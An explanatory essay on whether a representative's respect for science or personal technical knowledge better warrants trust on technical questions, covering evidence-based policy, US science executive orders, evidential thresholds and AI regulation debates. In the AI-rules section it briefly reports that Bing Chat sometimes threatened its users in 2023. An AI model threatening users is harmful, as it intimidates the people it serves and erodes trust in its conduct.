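# Respect for science or technical knowledge: what makes a representative a good guide on technical questions

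## The claim that respect for science matters more than knowledge

Elected representatives vote on vaccine rules, reactor licences, pesticide limits and many other matters that few of them have studied. Some voters therefore look for candidates who know the subject, or at least have scientific training. Others think a representative's own knowledge matters less than respect for science, which roughly means being willing to find out what the evidence shows before taking a position and to support the people who gather it. They usually add that officials who dismiss expertise handle technology policy badly.

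Robert Crease (2012), a philosopher at Stony Brook University, argued for respect in *How to vote*, a one-page column written for *Physics World* a month before that year's US elections. He called himself a single-issue voter whose issue was respect for science. He wanted candidates to respect "the scientific process and its infrastructure", by which he meant the institutions that find things out. They did not need to know much science or be "able to recite π or the periodic table". He did not especially want scientists in office, because scientists tend to wait for definitive answers and politicians often have to act before the data are in.

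Crease illustrated this with Hurricane Irene, which had cut the power to his home the year before. Meteorologists could not predict the storm's exact path or strength, and they said their models would not get much better without more research. A politician could respond by reinforcing safety measures and paying for the research, or he could ignore the warnings, call the meteorologists a dishonest cabal and cut their funding. Crease conceded that this was a "stupid example", since nobody sane would choose the second course, but he thought more and more candidates were choosing a version of it on climate change, vaccines and evolution. The sensible politician doesn't need to know any meteorology, but he does need to see that an uncertain forecast is still worth acting on.

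Crease then named three members of Congress. Paul Ryan, the Republican candidate for vice-president, had written in 2009 that leading climatologists were bending their methods to "intentionally mislead the public", and later voted to eliminate the White House's climate advisers. Todd Akin, a Republican who sat on the House science committee, had said that pregnancy from rape is rare because the female body can prevent it, a claim that many studies contradict. Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to put radiation warnings on mobile phones, although federal scientific agencies saw no evidence that such radiation can break the bonds in DNA.

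### The terms

A *technical question* is a question of fact or prediction that takes specialist training to answer well, such as whether a reactor design meets a stated safety standard. How safe reactors ought to be is not a technical question, even if engineers have opinions about it.

An *expert* is someone markedly more reliable than most people on questions in a given domain, because of better evidence and methods. An expert need not be right most of the time. A seismologist may forecast earthquakes badly and still do it far better than anyone else. A *novice* is someone who cannot assess the evidence in a domain directly. An expert in one domain can be a novice in another, as a brain surgeon is about reactors. Every representative, including one with a doctorate, is a novice on most of the technical questions that come to a vote.

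*Respect for science* is a consistent willingness to inquire before deciding, to let findings change one's view, and to support the institutions that produce them. The willingness must be consistent because anyone can respect findings they like.

*Dismissing expertise* means rejecting what experts have found without a reason to doubt its reliability. Someone who rejects a finding because the sample was tiny, or because the same laboratory has been wrong before, is disagreeing with experts without dismissing them. Of Crease's three cases, Akin fits this definition most clearly, since he contradicted the studies and gave no reason to doubt them.

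Ryan's case is harder to judge, because a charge of fraud does bear on reliability. He made the charge a few weeks after hackers released e-mails from climatologists at the University of East Anglia, so he could cite them. But several inquiries in 2010 cleared those scientists of fraud, and a politician who respects findings would have withdrawn the charge.

Kucinich is an even harder case. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed the radiation from phones as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because of studies of brain tumours among phone users, so he could cite experts of his own. Two people who both respect science can disagree about how much evidence should trigger a warning label. Crease called the bill "shameless posturing", which is more than his evidence supports.

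### The argument in five premises

Crease was writing a column and left several steps unstated. Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. On technical questions, experts are more reliable than people who are not experts.
2. No representative can know enough about every technical question, so all of them must rely on others.
3. A representative who respects science gains from the experts' reliability, and one who dismisses expertise does not.
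4. It is possible to separate the factual part of a policy question from the choice of aims.
5. Voters can observe whether a candidate respects science, and the attitude carries over from one issue to another.

Therefore, respect for science is a better ground than personal knowledge for trusting a representative on technical questions.

The conclusion is narrower than Crease's voting rule. He called respect for science a "necessary qualification", and a candidate can fully respect science and still be corrupt or want things that a voter abhors. A single-issue voter would have to overlook these problems, which the five premises don't justify.

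Suppose a legislature faces 100 yes-or-no technical questions (the numbers here are invented). A novice who guesses gets 55 right, and experts in the relevant field get 80. A representative who is an expert on five of the questions and dismisses other people's expertise on the remaining 95 can expect to get about 56 right (5 × 0.80 + 95 × 0.55). A colleague who knows nothing but always follows the experts gets 80. The first representative does much worse because her knowledge covers so few of the questions.

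The colleague, however, has to find the real experts. If she finds them only some of the time and guesses otherwise, she still comes out ahead once she finds them on more than five questions in 100. But suppose that when she misses the real experts she falls in with confident impostors, who are right only 40 times in 100. Then she must find the real ones on at least 41 questions just to beat the scientist who listens to nobody. So the premise that respect lets a representative share in the experts' reliability depends heavily on whether a novice can tell an expert from an impostor. (A scientist who also respects other people's expertise does as well as anyone in this example. Knowledge and respect compete only as grounds for trust.)

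Crease himself separates facts from aims. In his account, politicians supply "socially desirable visions" and plans for reaching them, while scientists supply data that may enter into the plans. Akin's remark illustrates this separation and how little it sometimes settles. He was defending his opposition to abortion after rape, but he could have accepted every study of pregnancy from rape and still opposed abortion, because his opposition did not have to rest on the biology.

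Crease also claimed that candidates' views about science matter because they "tend to reflect how the candidate approaches other issues". He looked at web pages, public statements and voting records, and sensibly asked whether a candidate inquires first or decides first and then picks out facts to fit. But he gave no evidence that attitudes to science carry over to other issues, and one of his own examples counts against it. Kucinich, whom he faulted over phones, accepted the findings of climate science. If a candidate's respect for science varies by issue, a voter learns much less from seeing it on one issue.

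### Four traits that people confuse with one another

People arguing about science and politicians often fail to distinguish between having a science degree, knowing the issue, trusting scientists, and reasoning well from evidence. A politician can have any one of these without the others. Four hypothetical members of a legislature about to vote on licensing a new type of reactor illustrate the differences.

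Ruth Halloran earned a doctorate in organic chemistry thirty years ago. She has read nothing about the reactor, believes that nuclear engineers all say whatever the industry wants, and will vote against it because she disliked living near the last plant.

Dale Wickes never went to university. He has sat on the energy committee for fourteen years and can explain without notes the design's coolant, its fuel and the cost overruns on its predecessors. But he made up his mind during his first campaign, tells audiences that scientists find whatever their grants pay for, and remembers mainly the facts that help his side.

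Martin Oyler trusts scientists. He has no degree and could not say how this reactor differs from any other. He agrees with a physicist who testifies that it is safe, and the next day he agrees with another who testifies that it is dangerous.

Teresa Bohn, a former insurance adjuster, has no scientific training, had never thought about reactors before this week, and finds scientists pompous. She asks how often comparable plants have failed, who counted the failures, and what would have to be true for the estimate to be badly wrong. When the answers contradict her position, she changes her vote.

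Respect for science, as defined above, combines Bohn's habit of asking questions and deferring to the answers with some of Oyler's goodwill. The goodwill is needed because Bohn might see no reason to pay for the regulator's research staff. Respect for science doesn't require Halloran's doctorate or Wickes's fourteen years, though Wickes, unlike the others, would notice if a witness got the coolant wrong.

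Campaigns may talk about degrees partly because a voter can check a degree in a minute, while finding out how a candidate reasons takes much longer.

### The claim in recent elections

Before the 2022 midterms, Scientific American's editors made a version of the argument in *On Election Day, Vote for Candidates with Science-Based Policies*. They saw "overwhelming scientific support for pursuing one policy direction over another" on abortion and gender-affirming care, the pandemic, guns and climate. They wrote that some candidates followed the evidence while others acted as if it did not exist, and they urged readers to "vote for science".

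Crease asked how candidates reach their positions, whereas the editors asked which positions they hold. A politician like Oyler could support every policy on the editors' list without having looked into any of them. Going from findings to policies also makes it much harder to separate facts from aims. The editors cited about 50 papers comparing women who had an abortion with women who were turned away. A legislator can learn a good deal from those papers about the effects of a ban, but not what moral standing a fetus has, which is the basis of many supporters' case for bans. Crease had included a Democrat, but the editors faulted only Republicans by name, which helps to explain the charge that "pro-science" is a partisan label.

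In the November 2026 midterms, 314 Action Fund backed a simpler idea, that voters should elect scientists and doctors. The fund is a political action committee, a body that raises and spends money on campaigns, and it supports Democrats with scientific or medical backgrounds. By July it had put $12 million into the year's races, more than in any earlier cycle, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats with science backgrounds see $12 million boost from STEM PAC* (2026). 314 Action (2025) had argued that doctors and scientists were the candidates voters trusted most. Political Wire's *The Blue Tsunami Swept Doctors and Scientists Into Office* (2026) reported that 14 of the fund's 17 candidates for the US House won.

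*Meet the Doctors and Scientists Who Won in the Midterms* (Haupt, 2026) highlights four Democratic winners: Annie Andrews, a pediatrician elected to the Senate from South Carolina; a microbiologist in Georgia; Daniel Biss, a mathematician in Illinois; and Amy Acton, the next governor of Ohio. Acton is a doctor who once ran Ohio's health department, according to *The STEM Swing* (Knurick, 2026). Biss has a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked on combinatorics and topology, according to *수학·의학·생물학·공학⋯과학자들, 美의회 대거 입성* (Kim, 2026), a Korean summary of *New York Times* reporting.

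At least one of the newcomers, John Cowan, is a Republican. Mitchell (2026), in *U.S. House District 11*, described him as a neurosurgeon running for an open seat in a heavily Republican part of Georgia, and WSB Radio's *Georgia House races bring familiar faces and new winners to Congress* (2026) confirmed that he won. Simmons-Duffin (2026) pointed out in *It was a big night for doctors to win seats in Congress* that most of the doctors who have served in Congress were Republicans.

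It is hard to tell from these results what voters think of science. Democrats did well across the country and 314 Action backed only Democrats, so a count of its wins can't show how many of the same candidates would have won if they had been lawyers. The group's president told the *New York Times* that voters were rejecting two terrible years for science and public health, Kim reported, and perhaps some were. Most people in both parties trust scientists, but the share is higher among Democrats. Eos' *Hundreds of Candidates Put the Science in Political Science* cites a Pew Research Center poll released in January 2026, in which 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest.

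The case for electing scientists also requires that scientific training improve judgement on technical questions in general, a premise Crease did not use. Kristin Hook's *How the Newly Elected Congress Can Save Public Health* (2026) comes close to asserting it. Hook is a biologist who advised Congress on science at its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, and now directs science policy at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. She ran for a House seat in Texas this year and lost. She writes that she learned from the pandemic that people die when policymakers lack "the scientific background needed to evaluate evidence", and that she began to wonder why she was educating members of Congress when she could become one. Her training would have helped her with a vaccine bill, but she would have had to rely on other people to judge a reactor licence, as the other members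 would.

Hook criticizes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, for having no scientific expertise and for spending years discrediting established science and medical experts. In Crease's view, the lack of expertise would not matter much in a politician who had not also tried to discredit science and experts.

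## What evidence-based decision-making means and how much evidence it requires

Politicians of both parties call their decisions evidence-based, even when they disagree completely about what the evidence shows. The phrase comes from medicine, where it had a fairly exact meaning.

*Evidence based medicine* (Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues, 1996) defines the practice as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in caring for individual patients. The paper responded to doctors who feared that the new movement would reduce medicine to following set rules or help managers cut costs. It argues that a good doctor combines research with her own skill in diagnosis and with what the patient wants. Research can inform that skill but never replace it, because even an excellent study may not apply to a particular patient.

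Sackett and colleagues held that the best kind of evidence depends on the question. To find out whether a treatment works, they wanted randomised trials, since weaker methods often make useless treatments look good. These trials assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that a difference in results probably comes from the treatment. To learn how accurate a diagnostic test is, they recommended studying a cross-section of patients who might have the disease, and to learn how a disease usually develops, following patients from an early stage. Where nobody had run a suitable trial, the doctor should use the next best evidence.

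They also wrote that a general physician would have had to read 19 articles a day, every day of the year, to keep up with the journals, and that British consultants reported reading for well under an hour a week. If doctors cannot keep up with medicine, a representative who votes on medicine, reactors and pesticides cannot keep up with the research on all three.

In government, evidence-based decision-making means choosing on the basis of stated aims and an explicit and fair use of the best available evidence. The use is explicit if outsiders can see which findings mattered and why, and fair if it includes the findings that count against the choice. The stated aims take the place of the patient's wishes in medicine. The analogy is weakest here, because a doctor can ask one patient whether a few more months of life are worth the nausea, while a legislature voting on a pesticide acts for farmers,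 farm workers and shoppers, who want different things.

### What the US government counts as evidence

The *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019) defines evidence as "information produced as a result of statistical activities conducted for a statistical purpose". Statistical activities are collecting or analysing data to describe the economy, society or the natural environment, or groups within them. An estimate of how many people found jobs after a training programme is evidence under this definition. A stress test of one reactor vessel and a nurse's account of one patient's reaction to a vaccine probably aren't, though a sensible official would want to hear about both.

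The definition is narrow because the Act mainly concerns data and the evaluation of government programmes. Each agency must list the policy questions it wants to answer, the data and methods it will use, and any obstacles it faces. The agency's head must also appoint an Evaluation Officer based on expertise, without regard to party. An agency can do all this and then ignore the answers. Members of both parties supported the Act, and Donald Trump signed it in January 2019.

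A week into his presidency, Joe Biden told agencies to make "evidence-based decisions guided by the best available science and data", in a memorandum that the Federal Register printed as *Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021). He did not define evidence, but he asked his budget director to consider a wide range of methods for agencies' plans, including randomised trials, pilot projects, surveys, ethnography and consultation with communities. He said political considerations should never influence findings, and he required every agency to put a senior career employee, someone who normally stays when presidents change, in charge of scientific integrity.

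Trump revoked the memorandum when he returned to office. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). He began it by complaining that, under Biden, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had accepted a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools during the pandemic. He also complained that the fisheries service had relied on a worst-case projection for right whales that the service itself thought was "very likely" wrong. That complaint, at least, was well founded, since a federal appeals court had already overturned the whale decision because the service had sought out the worst case.

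The order sets nine criteria for "gold standard science". The research must be reproducible, transparent, free of conflicts of interest and subject to unbiased peer review. Researchers must test hypotheses that could be proved false, be open about error and uncertainty, collaborate across disciplines, be sceptical of their own findings and assumptions, and accept negative results. Agencies must also weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, and publish the data and models behind influential findings.

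Few scientists would object to any of the nine. In *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*, Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the order as a "sea-change." Many scientists also worry about the reproducibility crisis, which is the frequent failure of researchers to get the same result when they repeat a published study.

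But good studies often miss one or two of the criteria. Harvard EELP's *Environmental Justice Tracker* compared the 2025 order with a rule from Trump's first term, under which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was to rely only on studies with public data. Many studies of pollution and health use confidential medical records, which researchers cannot publish. The order makes an exception for privacy, but data transparency still counts towards a study's quality, so an official could rate such a study lower.

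Someone therefore has to judge when a study that meets seven of the nine criteria is good enough. Under Biden, a career employee was responsible for scientific integrity. Under Trump's order, a "senior appointee" handles alleged violations and can have an agency's scientific information corrected. This person is a presidential appointee or a political member of the senior civil service, and may consult scientists but doesn't have to. EHN's *Trump's "gold standard science" order gives politics control over public health* summarizes David Michaels and Wendy Wagner's objection in the journal *Science* that appointees could now override agency scientists.

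Daniel (2025) reported in *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, defended the arrangement as democratic. He argued that taxpayers pay for the research, so their representatives should help direct it. This is a good reason to let appointees choose which research to fund, because that choice depends on aims. But whether a study of formaldehyde is sound is a technical question on which most appointees are novices, so his argument is a poor reason to let them rule on it. A career official may also have strong political views, but her job depends less on pleasing the president.

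Both presidents told agencies to revisit work done under the previous administration. Biden told them to revise reports and data published since January 20, 2017 that conflicted with his principles. Trump told them to review regulations and scientific evaluations from the four years after January 20, 2021.

### How agencies have applied the 2025 order

The order changed little at first. Daniel found that the plans of the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies mostly continued or extended existing policies. Maryam Zaringhalam, who had worked in Biden's science office, thought this showed that nothing had needed restoring. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation was more hopeful, and praised the National Science Foundation for writing that scientists needed "cultural change" before they would value negative results.

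The EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists eleven activities from August 2025 to January 2026. Several were routine, such as renewing the charters of three scientific advisory committees. Others could matter a good deal, including a new assessment of fluoride's toxicity and a proposal to change how the agency evaluates chemicals already in use. The EPA wrote that it follows the nine criteria in all its scientific work, but it was still developing ways to measure whether it does.

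In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, the critics Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) list other decisions in which officials cited the order while removing or discounting research. In June 2025, the government's weather and ocean agency shut climate.gov, its main public site on climate science. The agency cited the order in a banner but did not explain which criterion the site had failed.

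In March 2026 the EPA appealed to gold standard science when it proposed weaker limits on ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. According to Gehrke and Pacenza, chemical industry consultants produced the newer studies that make the gas look less toxic, and the industry's trade association helped fund them. Industry funding doesn't make a study wrong, but Trump's own criteria for gold standard science include freedom from conflicts of interest, so by his standard the EPA should have given those studies less weight.

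The EPA also replaced its independent research office in 2025 with a unit inside the administrator's office, as Graham (2026) reported in *EPA's research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says*. Gehrke and Pacenza date the old office's dissolution to February 2026 and write that the new one has about 1,200 fewer employees. They quote an agency memo under which research "must be supported by appropriate political leadership". The EPA described the change as putting science "at the forefront of rulemakings".

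The Energy Department's report on climate change is harder to defend. It concluded that greenhouse gases do less damage than most scientists think. Zaringhalam told Daniel that the department had skipped its regular peer review. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had skirted the law when he assembled the small group of like-minded scientists who wrote the report, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda*. By then the EPA had used the report to support a proposal on vehicle emissions.

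The Star Tribune's *Why Trump's push for 'gold-standard science' has researchers alarmed* had already reported that an administration report on children's health cited nonexistent studies.

Gehrke and Pacenza work for an advocacy group and picked bad cases, while the EPA picked flattering ones, so it is hard to tell how typical either set is. Still, the climate report alone shows that a government can announce strict standards of evidence and fail to meet them, so voters can't learn much about a politician's respect for science from the standards he announces.

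### Why a policy that worked elsewhere may fail here

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argued in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) that even officials who apply good standards and find an excellent trial of a policy still have much of the work to do. The trial shows that the policy worked in the place and among the people the researchers studied, but a legislature needs to know whether it will work in its own jurisdiction.

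One of their cases is class size. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to smaller or larger classes, and those in the smaller classes learned more. In 1996, California began paying schools across the state to shrink their early-grade classes. The state suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and rooms, so schools hired many teachers without full credentials and turned libraries and gyms into classrooms. Evaluators could not attribute any clear gain in learning to the smaller classes.

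Another case is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which taught mothers how to feed their children better and gave extra food to those who needed it. Malnutrition fell, but a similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. In many Bangladeshi families the husband did the shopping and the mother-in-law decided who ate what, so the programme was teaching mothers who did not control the food.

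Cartwright and Hardie concluded that officials also need to know two things about a policy that worked elsewhere. The first is whether it can affect the outcome in the same way in the new place, which was the problem in Bangladesh. The second is whether the new place has the conditions that helped the policy work, which Cartwright and Hardie called support factors and which California did not have enough of.

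Support factors can greatly change the size of a policy's effect. Suppose a reading scheme raises a child's score by 10 points if a parent reads with the child at home, and otherwise has no effect. In a trial town where 80% of parents do this, the average gain is 8 points. In a district where 20% do, the average gain is 2. A legislator who expected the trial result in that district would overestimate the gain by 6 points, even though the trial was accurate.

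The trial report often won't contain these facts, because the researchers may never have noticed what was helping. Teachers, nurses and local officials may know them, and so may a representative who knows her district well. This knowledge has little to do with a science degree, but it is knowledge of the subject, and it matters more than Crease's column suggests.

The objection applies more strongly to some policies than to others. A chemical that poisons people in Ohio will also poison people in Oregon, although they may be exposed to less of it. Programmes that depend on how people behave are less likely to work the same way elsewhere. Politicians can also abuse the objection. "My district is different" is a reason to doubt a finding only if the speaker can name a difference that would change the result.

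### Evidence-based, evidence-informed and expert-approved

Some people prefer the term *evidence-informed* policy because evidence never settles a decision alone. An evidence-based decision, as defined here, also needs stated aims, so the two terms are closer than they sound. The difference is in what officials may do after reading the evidence.

Suppose a minister funds a drug-education programme because parents like it, even though he has read a careful review which found that it has no effect on drug use. His decision is evidence-informed, since he read the review. It would be evidence-based only if he admitted that his aim was to reassure parents and had some reason to think the programme does that. The term "evidence-informed" makes it easy for politicians to claim credit for reading research that didn't affect their decisions.

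An *expert-approved* decision is one that experts in the field endorse, which is different from an evidence-based one. In the 1980s many cardiologists prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to patients who had survived a heart attack. Irregular beats predicted sudden death, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives, but nobody had tested whether it did. In a large randomised trial, patients on two of the drugs later died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

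A decision can also rest on good evidence even if experts oppose it. A city that lowers a speed limit because of sound crash data is acting on evidence, even if its traffic engineers oppose the change because they care more about journey times. But for someone who cannot interpret the crash data, the engineers' opinion is still evidence, and often the best she can get.

### How much evidence is enough

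People who agree on these definitions can still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. A calculation with invented numbers helps explain this.

A legislature is considering a rule that would cost $2 billion and prevent a $50 billion harm that may not occur. If the probability of the harm is *p*, the expected cost of doing nothing is 50*p* billion dollars, so acting is better when *p* is above 2/50, or 4%. This figure is the *evidential threshold*, the probability of harm or benefit at which acting becomes better than not acting.

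The legislature can often also order a study. Suppose the study costs $0.1 billion and settles the question, but a fifth of any harm occurs before it reports. If the study finds that the harm is real, $10 billion of it has already occurred, and the legislature must then pay $2 billion for the rule. The expected cost of studying first is therefore 0.1 + 12*p* billion dollars.

| Probability of harm | Act now | Do nothing | Study first |
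|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 20% | 2 | 10 | 2.5 |

*Expected costs in billions of dollars.*

If *p* is 3%, studying first is easily the best choice. If it is 20%, the legislature should act at once, even though the harm probably won't occur. With these numbers, studying first is the best choice whenever *p* is between about 0.3% and 16%. If half the harm would occur before the study was finished, the legislature should act at once when *p* is about 7% or higher.

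Now consider a politician who will not support any rule until the experts are 95% sure. If the only alternative is doing nothing, 95% is the right threshold for a rule that costs 95% of the harm it prevents, which here would be $47.5 billion. So he is treating a $2 billion rule as though it cost nearly as much as the disaster. He may have his reasons. Perhaps he thinks the official estimate leaves out lost freedom or lost inventions. But then he is making a claim about costs, and he should defend it as one. The evidence about the hazard cannot tell him to wait for near-certainty. (Philosophers discuss the choice between such errors under the name of inductive risk.)

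Suppose the legislature passes the rule now, runs the study as well, and recovers three-quarters of the rule's cost by repealing it if the danger turns out not to be real. With a 20% chance that the danger is real, the expected cost falls to $0.9 billion, less than half that of any option in the table. With a 3% chance, it is about $0.65 billion, so studying first is still slightly better.

In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because rats that ate large amounts of it had developed bladder tumours. Congress blocked the ban, asked for more research and required a warning label in the meantime. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a process that does not occur in humans. Congress had been right to prefer the label to the ban, but it didn't repeal the label requirement until 2000.

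Trump's 2025 order tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent. This is partly sound, because an official who presents an unlikely scenario as likely misreports the science. But an official who honestly reports a 3% chance and then acts on it may be making a good decision. Whether a precaution is excessive depends on the burdens it imposes and the harm it might prevent, so a scientist cannot tell from the data alone whether a scenario is "overly precautionary".

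The CDC, part of Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health department, has also asked for near-certainty. Since November 2025 it has said on its autism page that the statement that vaccines do not cause autism is "not an evidence-based claim", because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to it, as Gehrke and Pacenza recount. No study can rule out every possible effect. Researchers have looked for this one for decades in very large groups of children and have not found it. If that isn't enough to make a claim evidence-based, hardly any claim in medicine qualifies. A parent has to compare the tiny remaining possibility with the known danger of measles.

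### The dispute over evidence and AI rules

The same disagreement appears in the debate about regulating artificial intelligence. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophes. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat in Congress, and several colleagues urged Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to reject it, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harms. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

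Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quoted both politicians and argued that demands for evidence can become a way to delay. They described how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had paid for doubtful science and then insisted that nobody knew enough to act. To make the point, they printed three statements without names and left the reader to guess who made each one. One came from Lofgren's letter, another from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the third from a physicist who opposed action on climate change in 1990.

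The similarity between the three proves less than it seems to, because people use the same words whether they ask for evidence honestly or dishonestly. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas the catastrophes in the California debate were predictions. Industries have abused the demand for evidence, and a legislator should remember that when a company makes it, but this history doesn't show that the demand is wrong in a particular case.

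A better argument from Casper and colleagues is that companies hold some of the evidence and have little reason to publish facts that might lead to regulation. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. If a legislature waits for evidence that only the companies have, and doesn't require them to hand it over, it has in effect chosen to wait indefinitely.

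Casper and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and a poor understanding of the risks can be a reason to postpone it. *Process* regulation governs how developers work, for instance by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. When the risks are poorly understood, these rules should come sooner because they produce the missing evidence. They listed 15 such measures and found that the United States had adopted very few by February 2025.

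The threshold example mostly supports Casper and colleagues. Studying first was the cheapest choice for probabilities from about 0.3% to 16%, a sixtyfold range, so people who disagree widely about the chance of an AI disaster could still agree on measures that produce information. But Casper and colleagues go too far when they call the downside of registration "practically negligible", because they compare the paperwork with the whole list of risks from AI instead of the part of the risk that registration would remove, which may be small.

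Newsom had meanwhile asked three academics to lead a study of what California should do. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025). They wanted policy to follow evidence, in which they included modelling, simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing (where testers try to make a system misbehave) as well as harms that have already happened. They argued that the science of evaluating AI is too young for the strict standards of medicine. They recommended what they called "evidence-generating policy", including published safety information, outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harms.

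This is close to what Casper and colleagues wanted, although they had criticised an earlier article by several of the same people. They found its proposals too vague and pointed out that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

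The best argument for waiting, which holds even if AI is dangerous, is that a legislature may regulate the wrong thing if it acts before it understands a technology, and that rules are hard to remove. Many proposals, for example, apply to models built with more than a set amount of computing power, which is a crude measure of danger. Once a rule exists, firms build departments to comply with it, large companies find that it keeps out small competitors, and no legislator wants the blame if something goes wrong after repeal. Saccharin kept its warning label for 23 years even though nobody was making money from the label. The harm a rule does is also hard to see, because nobody knows which medicines or companies would have existed without it.

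Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that there is no past data with which to calibrate estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Without such data, a campaigner can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster. If the harm in the example were $50 trillion instead of $50 billion, a $2 billion rule would be worth passing at a probability of 0.004%, which nobody can tell from zero.

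These are strong reasons against permanent bans based on thin evidence, but weaker reasons against reporting rules, which are less burdensome and could supply the data that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. Some opponents fear that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That answer is a little too optimistic, because alarming information can persuade people and still be misleading, as the rat studies were. But delaying action can also allow harm that nobody can undo.

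Whoever supplies the evidence for a policy may end up steering that policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little sign that comments alone let businesses gain control over regulators by swamping them with technical information, as earlier scholars had warned could happen. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and more law. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers counted citations, so they could not tell what a company knew about its own models and left out.

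By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three provide for evaluations and would give a new regulator in the Commerce Department the power to stop dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

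The evaluations would produce the kind of evidence both sides say they want. The regulator would still have to decide how likely a disaster must be before it stops a model, and that threshold depends on what would be lost by stopping the model.

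## Deferring to experts or weighing what they say

A representative who respects science lets findings change her view, but this doesn't settle how much they should change it. Suppose an engineer tells her that a reactor vessel would survive the strongest earthquake expected at its site. She has seen photographs of cracks in an older vessel and is inclined to doubt him. She could set the photographs aside and accept his judgement. Or she could treat his judgement as strong evidence and the photographs as weaker evidence against it, and end up somewhat less confident than he is.

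A representative can defer to experts, which philosophers call preemption, or weigh what they say. The imaginary colleague got 80 out of 100 technical questions right by deferring every time. If weighing works better, respect for science should mean something less submissive than deference.

### Zagzebski's thesis and its source in Raz

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended deferring in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that a person should take someone as an authority if the person conscientiously judges that believing what the authority believes is more likely to lead to the truth than working it out alone. The authority's belief then gives the person a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite.

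A person can replace her reasons and still remember them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver in a hurry still wants to keep going and knows what the fine is, but if she accepts the law's authority, she doesn't weigh these things at every junction.

Zagzebski took the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who developed it in the 1980s to explain how governments and courts can have authority. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, Raz writes, his ruling is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends" (quoted in Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right to tell me what to do*). If they kept arguing the merits afterwards, there would have been no point in asking him. But Raz said only that an authority's requirement should replace "some" of a person's other reasons, a limit that Zagzebski's thesis doesn't have.

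Experts also differ from governments, which can create reasons to act. A law that tells everyone to drive on the left, for example, gives drivers a new reason to do so. An expert can pass on good reasons for a belief but can't create them, according to Keren in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*. If the engineer has no good reason to think the vessel is sound, his saying so gives the representative only a misleading reason to believe it.

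### The track-record argument in numbers

Raz's main argument for preemption is about error rates. Suppose a person makes up her own mind first and then, where the authority disagrees with her, gives his answer some extra weight. In the cases where this changes her answer, her error rate falls to his, but in the rest it stays as high as it was. She therefore does best by always adopting his answer.

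In an invented example, an adviser and a representative each answer 100 questions that have two possible answers. The adviser is right 90% of the time and the representative 60%. Their errors are independent, so the representative is no more likely to be wrong on the questions the adviser gets wrong than on the others.

| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Representative right** | 54 | 6 |
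| **Representative wrong** | 36 | 4 |

If she always defers, she gets 90 right. The adviser is right on 36 of the 42 questions where they disagree. If she overrides him on a random fifth of those 42, she gains 1.2 right answers and loses 7.2 on average, so her score falls to 84. People override experts when they feel strongly, not at random, but the effect is the same if her strong feelings are no more accurate than her weak ones.

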